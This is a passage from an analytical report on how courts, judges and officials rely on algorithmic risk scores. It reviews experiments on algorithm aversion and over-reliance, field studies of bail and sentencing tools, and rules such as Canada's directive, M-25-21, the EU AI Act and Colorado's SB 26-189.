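| Arkansas | Care at home | Large cuts alleged | Agency hoped to save money | Formula barred for lack of public notice |
| *Bauserman* (Michigan) | Benefits, wages and heavy penalties | 85% of fully automated findings wrong | Penalties helped to fund the agency | Claimants could sue the state |
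| *Kisting-Leung* | Health cover | None proved yet | Savings alleged | Claim proceeds even under deferential review |
| SyRI | Privacy | None; the model was secret | Used only in poorer areas | Legislation struck down |
| *Bridges* | Privacy, slightly affected | No clear evidence | Bias never tested | Police use unlawful |
| *SCHUFA* | A loan | Not examined | None raised | Score can count as the decision |
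| *Dun & Bradstreet* | A €10 phone contract | Not examined | None raised | Right to an explanation |
| Uber (2023) | Livelihood | Not established | None raised | Human review close to symbolic |
| *Haghshenas* | A work permit | None shown | None raised | Deference to the officer |
| *Hamilton* (Horizon) | Prison and reputation | Bugs could cause false shortfalls | Prosecutor was also the alleged victim | Convictions quashed |

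The most common deciding factor in these cases was that people could not inspect or contest a result. This was central in Houston, Idaho, Michigan and The Hague, and in *Dun & Bradstreet* and *Hamilton*. The Arkansas ruling on public notice concerned a related problem. In *Kisting-Leung* and the Uber case, the main issue was whether a person had really made the decision.

The stakes explain surprisingly little about how courts ruled. American judges considered them when deciding whether people had a right to any procedure, and the Arkansas court stopped the cuts quickly because of them. But Loomis lost even though he faced years in prison, and the woman in Austria won a case about a phone contract. High error rates strengthened the claims in Idaho and Michigan but were not enough by themselves, and judges who lacked good evidence about accuracy mostly avoided the subject. Partiality was never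 the sole ground for a ruling, though the Post Office's conduct came close to being one.

These cases are a skewed sample because people can sue only if they discover that software was involved, and their lawyers choose the arguments most likely to succeed. Judges are also used to deciding whether someone received notice and a fair chance to reply, which they can do without understanding statistics. The pattern therefore reflects what courts can comfortably decide more than what makes a score dangerous. The county could answer most of the objections that succeeded in these cases by publishing its point table, telling the man how it had reached a 5 and letting him correct his record, even if people with that score nearly always came back to court.

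## Do people rely on scores less when stakes are high or bias is suspected?

Publishing the point table would show the man why he scored a 5, but not how much that score will influence the judge. Psychologists and economists have studied how people use such scores in laboratories, courts and offices. Many people avoid relying on software when a decision seems serious, even if they know it is right more often than the alternative. They also discount advice from someone who stands to gain from it, but often by too little. Officials often override scores in real cases, but it is much less clear that they override the ones that are wrong.

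### Choosing a human for grave decisions

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid software even when it outperforms a human. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether it grows with the gravity of the decision in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. In November 2020 they asked 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert should do a job. Every student knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and earned €4 if the job succeeded. Only the job varied. Some students were given a grave one (driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files) and others a trivial one (matching couples, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather). The human was chosen by 49.3% of students with grave jobs, compared with 29.2% of those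 with trivial ones.

If those success rates held in real life, the students with grave decisions would get a good result about 65 times in 100, and the others about 67 times. Students who always chose the algorithm would get one 70 times in 100. Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people give up more accuracy when a mistake would be more harmful.

The stories differed in how familiar the technology was as well as in their stakes. Computers have helped forecast the weather for decades, while few people have ridden in a driverless car, so some students may not have believed that the algorithm drove better than a chauffeur. Earlier experiments had also disagreed. Filiz and colleagues cite one by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2020), in which distrust of algorithms varied with the context of the decision, and another by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021),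 in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error made no difference.

Members of the same research group then ran a cleaner test. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), 150 students read a single story about a company that needed advice from either a management consultant or a computer program. The consultant's success rate was again 60% and the program's 70%. Half the students read that the decision hardly mattered, and the other half that a mistake could ruin the company. In the first group, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% in the second. If the stakes had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The gap was wider among the 99 business students (11.5% against 36.2%), but a result for one subgroup is weaker evidence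 than the result for everyone.

The follow-up supports the original finding, but the effect was smaller. Both experiments took place at the same university, and the students' own reward was no larger when the decision was more serious.

Bank customers with their own money at risk behaved similarly. In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), some customers received investment advice from an AI alone, and others from a banker who worked with the AI and had the final say. Customers followed the banker's advice more closely, especially for riskier investments. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, but if it did not make the advice much better either, customers were deferring to the banker rather than responding to better advice. Similarly, if a court had an officer present a risk score in person, judges might rely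 on the score more, although it would be no more accurate.

### When people have money at stake

Researchers can also raise the stakes by paying people to be right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that nobody could defend following it as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer.

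In one of these experiments, which had 843 participants, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. With money at stake, people who could consult the model did so for an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when there was no money at stake. The money reduced requests for bad advice by only about a seventh. It raised these people's proportion of correct answers from 11% to 16%, but people without the model got about 27% right.

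With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. People without the model declined 41% of the questions, while people with it declined 8%, although on average they would have earned more by declining every one. Overconfidence probably explains part of this. In another of the experiments, with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 for people without the model and 75.9 for people with it. The pattern barely changed when the advice appeared unrequested, as a score does in a judge's papers.

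Ten cents is a small stake, and participants who did not remember the film had little to go on except the model, whereas a judge has a file and a defendant in front of her. But Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

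Higher stakes can even increase reliance on bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) invented a disease affecting creatures made of blocks and asked 52 people to diagnose it from pictures, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. In the high-stakes group, it was deadly, the bonus was £4.50, and participants would start to lose the bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. People in the high-stakes group took longer when they had the AI's help but were no more accurate, and they followed its wrong advice more often.

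Johnson also looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's correct initial answer. With low stakes, people who thought for longer were more likely to keep their answer, and a standard step up in decision time roughly tripled the odds. With high stakes, Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). One explanation he offers is that people under pressure who cannot check their own judgment let the AI take responsibility.

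This was a small experiment, and the manipulation may not have worked, since the typical participant in both groups gave the task the highest possible rating for importance. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2024), found the opposite. Online workers tried to spot fake reviews with an AI's help, and those who stood to lose more money used its advice more appropriately. The results may differ because most people have some idea of what a fake review looks like, but nobody has experience diagnosing block creatures. If so, pressure to be accurate would mainly help people who have some way to check the advice, though neither experiment tested this directly.

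### Judges with real scores

Most of these participants were students or online workers. Judges take decisions that affect real people, and they can draw on other evidence.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences but that judges often departed from the recommendations, rejecting 57% of those for diversion and 27% of those against it. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants, who tended to get high risk scores. Using the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, and its influence declined over time.

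Judges who were lenient towards the young did not necessarily distrust the score. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would do him unusual harm, or that he is less to blame. In terms of decision theory, she has raised her threshold for prison without changing the weight she gives the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that Black defendants received longer sentences than white defendants with the same recommendation. That difference is harder to justify this way.

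Something similar happened in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made lenient bail the default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges did not follow the recommendations equally for the two groups. She argues that a recommendation changes judges' incentives as well as their information. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the recommendation was to release. People are unlikely to blame a judge for jailing someone who would have behaved well. Judges' reliance on a score may therefore depend more on the stakes for themselves than on the stakes for the defendant.

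In the first randomised field trial of a risk score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and his colleagues (2023) showed judges the PSA in a random selection of 1,891 cases. When judges saw it, they followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for new offences did not differ significantly from those in cases without the PSA, either overall or within each sex or racial group.

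The 70% figure overstates reliance, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. Rejecting the other recommendations also did little harm. Ben-Michael and his colleagues (2025) later analyzed the trial and found that replacing the judges with the PSA's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They found that replacing the judges with a large language model would also have made decisions worse.

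Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the opposite in another bail system in a 2023 working paper. When judges there overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them would have done about as well by choosing cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these better judges were less likely to release people whose case files showed aggravating circumstances. The worse judges often jailed people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The comparison covers only 62 judges, so this account of what the better ones did is tentative.

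The value of a right to override therefore depends on the judge who uses it, and judges vary a great deal. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions in more serious misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas. Individual magistrates treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of that disagreement may reflect different views about how much risk is acceptable rather than error. But if the judge at the detention hearing sets aside the score of 5, the result will depend heavily on who that judge is.

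Judges can also mistake the seriousness of a charge for the risk a defendant poses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and his colleagues of bail decisions, in which judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A serious charge may be a reason to worry more about a mistake, but it does not make a low-risk person likely to miss a hearing.

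### Experts who ignore or correct a score

Some officials appear to resist software errors. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similar models to predict who would be admitted to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

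Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Heavy reliance on the scores is therefore unlikely, but a smaller effect is still possible. The margin of error extends to about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the data are compatible with the higher score improving an applicant's chances by a quarter. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores also differed by only one step. Because officers saw a score for everyone, the experiment does not show whether having scores at all changed their decisions.

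The best evidence that officials can spot bad scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. A software fault caused their screening tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners also had other information, including what the caller had told them. Later work on the same office by Cheng and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and that the workers' decisions reduced this gap to 9 points.

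Human monitors do not always add this kind of protection. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to step in when a recommendation was least accurate. Officials also need enough independence to act on what they know. ICE officers almost never overrode their software's recommendations to detain someone, which may reflect limited freedom to disagree more than trust in the software.

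Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They describe a laboratory experiment in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The first conclusion is well supported for the few American tools that researchers have studied carefully. The conclusion about over-reliance is weaker. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations is not following them blindly, but she may still be accepting the ones she should reject. A judge who often overrides a score may also be relying on it too little, as most judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang seem to have done.

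### When people suspect bias

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments (2023), people in the Netherlands decided which teachers' contracts a school should not renew. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence. When that evidence contradicted the prediction, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in the sense of extra trust in machines.

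In the second experiment, which had 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction from either an algorithm or an expert if it matched a stereotype about a teacher's group. This selective reliance is particularly harmful when a score is biased. If a score is too harsh on one group, officials should discount it more for that group, but people who share the stereotype behind the bias will discount it less.

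The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find this pattern. They ran this second study shortly after the childcare benefits affair and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways too. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as people forget it.

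Suspicion of a financial interest changes people's behavior in a more predictable direction. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly. An adviser who had examined the jars more closely suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high. Some of the guessers with the second kind of adviser knew about the conflict of interest.

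Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret, and about $24 when the guesser knew about it. They apparently exaggerated more because they expected the guesser to discount their advice, and perhaps also because a warning made exaggeration feel fairer. People who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and their guesses became less accurate.

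Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) later found another way disclosure can backfire. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but sometimes felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

These were human advisers, and only some of this should apply to software. A published point table doesn't change when judges discount its scores, and a judge is unlikely to worry about giving offense by rejecting one. But disclosure alone would still leave her, like the people guessing at coins, knowing the direction of the bias and having to guess its size. The same is true of a reviewer who learns only how CMS pays the WISeR companies.

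### Do people and software do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. People with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when the person was more accurate, but adding the person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better when people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image.

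Someone who weighted each source correctly would, on average, do at least as well as the better one, so the loss shows that people often weight the sources badly or follow the AI in the wrong cases. In one group of experiments with risk scores, lay participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

Most of the experiments in this analysis used older systems, and few participants were trained officials. The film questions are a more recent test with a language model, and people there also did worse with access to the model than they would have done alone. But Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model that was nearly always wrong. Three stronger models they checked often answered most of the questions correctly, so using one of them would have harmed people's results less or even improved them.

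### Measured against decision theory

If both kinds of mistake become more harmful in the same proportion, a person should give a score the same weight as before and spend more effort checking it. Graver decisions instead led many of the students in Wolfsburg to switch to the less accurate source, which concern about mistakes, however great, cannot justify if they believed the stated success rates. Johnson's participants did spend more effort, but the extra time did not make them more accurate. Only the workers who looked for fake reviews responded roughly in line with the theory.

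Judges' reliance on scores is harder to assess because most field studies observe only their final decisions. From these, researchers cannot tell whether a judge distrusted the score or accepted it and applied a higher threshold. They could distinguish the two by asking judges to write down their own estimate of the risk before deciding.

People rely less on a source they know has a conflict of interest, as the theory recommends, but at least in the coin experiment they did not reduce their reliance enough. When the concern is group bias, some people follow a score more readily in the cases where they should trust it less.

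The screeners in Allegheny County came closest to using scores well, and they had information about each family that the software lacked. If the judge spends longer on the man's case because his liberty is at stake, asking him why he missed his two hearings might help her, but looking again at his score of 5 will not help much.

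## Which rules tie reliance on scores to the stakes or to partiality?

Written rules can require officials to check scores more carefully than they otherwise would. Governments in North America and Europe have adopted several such rules since 2018. Nearly all treat grave decisions differently from trivial ones, but most use a single threshold to separate the two. Some require tests for group bias, but hardly any limit what a company can earn from a harsh result.

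Most of the American rules would not help the man at the detention hearing, because they bind federal agencies or private businesses rather than county courts. A 2019 Idaho statute would help him by opening the data behind any pretrial risk tool to public inspection, letting defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and barring the tool's makers from claiming trade secrecy.

### Canada: four levels of impact

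Canada has the most finely graded rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. Level I decisions have little effect, and the effect is usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often permanent. In the 2024 text, the requirements at the two extremes were:

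| | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | Two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Explanation | A general account of common results, online | An explanation to the person with every refusal |
| Human decision | Not required | A person must make the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with checks that staff complete them |
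| Approval | None | Treasury Board |

A human must make the decision at levels III and IV. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, but kept the four levels.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets a system's level from a department's answers to 65 questions about its risks, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the points is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. The level measures the riskiness of the whole project, and questions about the stakes for people, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, carry only 52 of the points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of these questions and no points elsewhere would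 score 31%, which is level II, so it could refuse people with no human involved. In practice, a system that threatened people's income or liberty would usually pick up more points, for instance for using personal data.

Safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for measures such as consultation and data quality, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score. A system at 55% then drops to about 47%, which moves it from level III to level II and removes the need for a human decision. That is reasonable only if the safeguards prevent as many mistakes as the person would have. Under the instructions, departments should also pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This conflicts with decision theory, under which a department that knows less about its system should rely on it less.

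The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers tools that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The judge in *Haghshenas*, by contrast, treated the fact that an officer made the decision as a reason to ignore the software. The directive also requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it, a right South Wales Police lacked in *Bridges*.

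### One line between high stakes and the rest

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, has a single category of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees it. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it as a principal basis for decisions on matters such as pretrial detention, sentencing, benefits or the control of health-insurance costs.

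Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange human oversight. They must also collect feedback and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. The same requirements apply to decisions about loans and detention, although the memorandum says precautions should be proportionate to the risk.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum and appears to remain in force. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the system. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and civil society. This shared origin may help explain why minimum safeguards survived the change of president.

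An official can avoid the "principal basis" test by saying, as the judge in *Loomis* did, that the score was only one factor and that the result would have been the same without it. Agencies must publish a summary when they decide that a listed use is not high-impact, so outsiders can at least see the claim. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so ICE's detention software might be exempt if officials wrote all its rules, even though immigration detention is a listed use.

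The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets public benefits, rate people's credit, screen job applicants or help police assess the risk of reoffending. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and users must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties don't apply to a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles individuals, as most personal risk scores do. Like M-25-21, the Act excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

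Article 14 of the Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak protection, as the people guessing at coins still discounted biased advice too little. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

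### How much human involvement is enough?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Organizations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to scores that someone else relies on heavily to make a decision.

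The Dutch data protection authority has taken one of the strictest positions. According to Mondaq, the authority's draft guidance of April 2026 suggests that an organization using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions lawfully, because it cannot explain them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article by letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could make the decision instead. That proposal is separate from the omnibus law that delayed the AI Act, and it can take effect only if Parliament and the member states agree to it.

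Britain has loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally fully automate significant decisions, as long as they inform people, let them respond and offer human intervention. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A severe loss does not trigger them, so someone who loses a home through a decision based on ordinary financial data gets the weaker protection.

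California's privacy rules apply to businesses that use software to replace or "substantially replace" human decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education or health care. The main duties on automated decisions start in 2027. Businesses must notify people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out. Human review exempts a system only if the reviewer examines the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Mondaq notes that a reviewer who never departs from the recommendation may look like a rubber stamp, but an honest reviewer of a very accurate system would also seldom disagree with it. Employers can avoid the opt-out for some hiring tools only if the tool works for its purpose and does not discriminate, a rare case in which a tool's performance changes its user's duties.

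### Colorado and Connecticut

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that went through two years of delays and a federal lawsuit, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the earlier act's mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care.

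The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits, but exempts low-stakes and routine decisions. The law still applies when a human is involved in the decision. A person who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the result, consider the primary evidence, and know the main factors and limits behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". These requirements closely match what the screeners in Allegheny County did well.

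But companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase refers to commercial concerns but, unlike the *Mathews* test, not to what the person stands to lose. A company might therefore refuse to review a grave decision because such decisions take longest to examine.

The exemptions also cover some of the most serious cases. Health insurers and hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers, so the act gives no right to review to a patient whose insurer refuses to cover care. The act also excludes many fraud-prevention activities, although MiDAS in Michigan showed how much harm a false fraud finding can do. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

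The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11. Byte Back (2026) reports that they would set standards for when a tool materially influences a decision and for what counts as meaningful review, and gives the hearing date as October 26. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the draft reinforces the independence of the review. How much that helps will depend on whether "independence" extends to the reviewer's pay, which the statute does not mention.

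Connecticut's new rules on automated decisions cover only employment. They are part of an act the governor signed on May 27, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Employers must tell workers and applicants when software makes a decision about them or is a "substantial factor" in it. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* describes the law as favoring disclosure over design or audit requirements.

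Neither state requires tests for group bias, and both rely on existing discrimination law. In Connecticut, an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software, according to CBIA's *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*. In Colorado, a developer and the company using its tool share liability according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift its own share to the other. That gives both a financial reason to test. This incentive works only if somebody discovers the discrimination and sues, which is difficult for a person who sees only their own refusal and has no statistics on other applicants.

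### Who gains from a refusal?

Canada's list of risk areas includes the economic interests of the people affected but not those of the vendor or the department. M-25-21 requires agencies to record expected savings in the impact assessment and to have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment. That reviewer may still work for the office that wants the savings, and the memorandum does not address how the agency pays its vendor. The AI Act requires outside certifiers to be independent of anyone with an economic interest in the system they assess, but providers can certify most of the listed systems themselves.

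California's law on medical necessity, in force since January 2025, addresses the problem more directly. An insurer may use software to review requests, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. These rules protect patients more from uninformed decisions than from self-interested ones, since the clinician may work for the insurer, which saves money when care is denied. The law also sets no minimum time for reviewing a file.

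Some older health-insurance rules restrict how reviewers are paid. Many states pay private plans to run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Under section 438.210 of the federal Medicaid regulations, the states' contracts with these plans must say that "individuals or entities" that review care cannot be paid in a way that rewards them for denying necessary treatment. "Entities" should include software vendors. If so, a Medicaid plan could not easily copy WISeR's payment method, which gives vendors a share of what their refusals save Medicare. The Labor Department's rules for workplace health and disability plans similarly forbid plans from hiring, paying or promoting claims reviewers based on how likely they are to support refusals. This restriction is close to the safeguards Breyer recommended in *Glenn*, but it is aimed at individual staff and may not cover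 a company's fee.

| Rule | How it sorts by stakes | Group bias | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Four levels | Tests before launch | Not addressed |
| M-25-21 (US) | One high-impact category | Impact assessment and monitoring | Internal reviewer not involved in development |
| EU AI Act | Bans, then one high-risk list | Providers examine data | Outside certifiers must be independent |
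| GDPR Article 22 | Significant effects | Extra limits on sensitive data | Not addressed |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant effects | Extra limits on sensitive data | Not addressed |
| California privacy rules | Listed kinds of decision | Discrimination ends the hiring exception | Not addressed |
| Colorado | Listed areas, minus routine decisions | Existing discrimination law | Not addressed in the statute |
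| Connecticut | Employment only | Existing discrimination law | Not addressed |
| California medical necessity law | Refusals, delays and changes of care | Bans discriminatory use | Clinician decides, but may work for the insurer |
| Medicaid managed-care rule | Reviews of care | Not addressed | Bars pay that rewards refusals |

Rule-makers have limited incentives for people who review medical care, but they have mostly not applied similar limits to the companies that sell scoring systems.

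### Can the required reviewer do the job?

Most of these rules depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the software, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches rely on oversight that people generally cannot provide. In experiments, reviewers accept bad advice, reject good advice and misjudge how accurate the software is.

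Green thinks policies that require human oversight can leave people worse off than having no such policies. Once a law requires an overseer, an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise justify, because the overseer makes it look safe. If the software then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green would require agencies to give evidence that the software suits the decision and that their planned form of oversight works, and would have the public review that case before anyone uses the system. Michigan's results support his view, since human involvement did not make the state's fraud findings reliable.

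One reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may also be there to take responsibility, to treat the affected person with dignity, to slow the process down or to take over when the system fails. They argue that lawmakers should specify which of these jobs they want done and give the person the means to do it. This answers part of Green's case, because a hearing can be worth having even if it rarely changes the result, as Mashaw argued about due process. It does not justify a review that lasts 1.2 seconds per file, because a reviewer working at that speed does none of these jobs except absorb blame.

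*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that understanding, and intentions that fit the role. Colorado's definition covers the first two fairly well and touches on the third by forbidding the reviewer to default to the output. It leaves out the fourth, which financial interest can affect. A clinician whose employer earns money from each refusal may have a reason to let a wrong refusal stand, even with the authority, training and time to correct it.

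Green's demand for evidence also needs a way to produce it. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, had already proposed that agencies have officials decide a random sample of cases manually and compare the results with the software's. If Michigan had sent 100 of MiDAS's fully automated fraud cases to staff who did not see its findings, and the staff had decided correctly, they would have disagreed with MiDAS about 85 times. Random selection matters because agencies can otherwise choose measures that flatter them. Engstrom and Ho describe how Sunnyvale, a Californian city famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance, changed the weights in its index when the score fell and later abandoned the overall measure.

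Manual decisions can also be wrong, so a disagreement is only a reason to investigate. The comparison is still fairer to software than Green's critique alone, because the office that would otherwise decide is often flawed too, as the errors in food-assistance refusals show. To test oversight as well, an agency would need a third group of cases, in which officials see the score before deciding. None of the rules in the table expressly requires an agency to find out whether its reviewers make the software's decisions better or worse.

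## Should reliance on scores follow the courts' weighting?

Most of these rules require more care with scores when a decision is grave, and a few try to keep people with a financial interest from reviewing the scores. Lawmakers may be right to borrow this approach from the courts, or they may be copying a practice whose reasons apply only to human decision-makers. Scholars disagree, partly because "relying less" on a score can mean checking it more carefully, giving it less weight or refusing to consider it. A good argument for one of these may not support the others.

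### The case for the same weighting

Courts look harder at a decision when a mistake would do great harm or when the decision-maker may have slanted it. Neither reason depends on the decision-maker being human, so both should apply to scores. A man who is needlessly jailed for four months suffers the same loss whether the error came from a judge or a point table. A company that earns a fee for each refusal has the same reason to refuse whether its staff write the refusals or adjust the software that produces them.

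That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that officials should give a score less weight. A court that stops deferring to an agency usually has the agency's reasons, the other side's reply and time to study both. A judge who sets aside the score at a detention hearing may have only her own quick impression to replace it, and so may end up deciding with less information. The comparison with courts supports more checking in grave cases, provided the check catches more errors than it adds.

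The courts are also inconsistent, so anyone who wants officials to copy them has to say which practice to copy. Courts tie scrutiny to stakes most consistently in the *Mathews* test for procedures, but Calo and Citron note Citron's earlier argument that this test suits software badly. The test assumes that a safeguard is cheap to provide for one person but expensive to provide for everyone, which is true of a hearing. Vetting software, however, has a large one-time cost and then protects everyone the software scores.

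Suppose a county scores 10,000 people a year and a hearing costs $500. Hearings for everyone would cost $5 million, while a $200,000 audit of the score would cost $20 a person. The audit can be worth paying for even if each person stands to lose little. Officials weighing the stakes of a scoring system should therefore consider the total harm a fault could cause as well as the harm to one person. A score used to decide a million phone contracts may need as much testing as one used to decide a few hundred detentions.

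### When the score is more accurate

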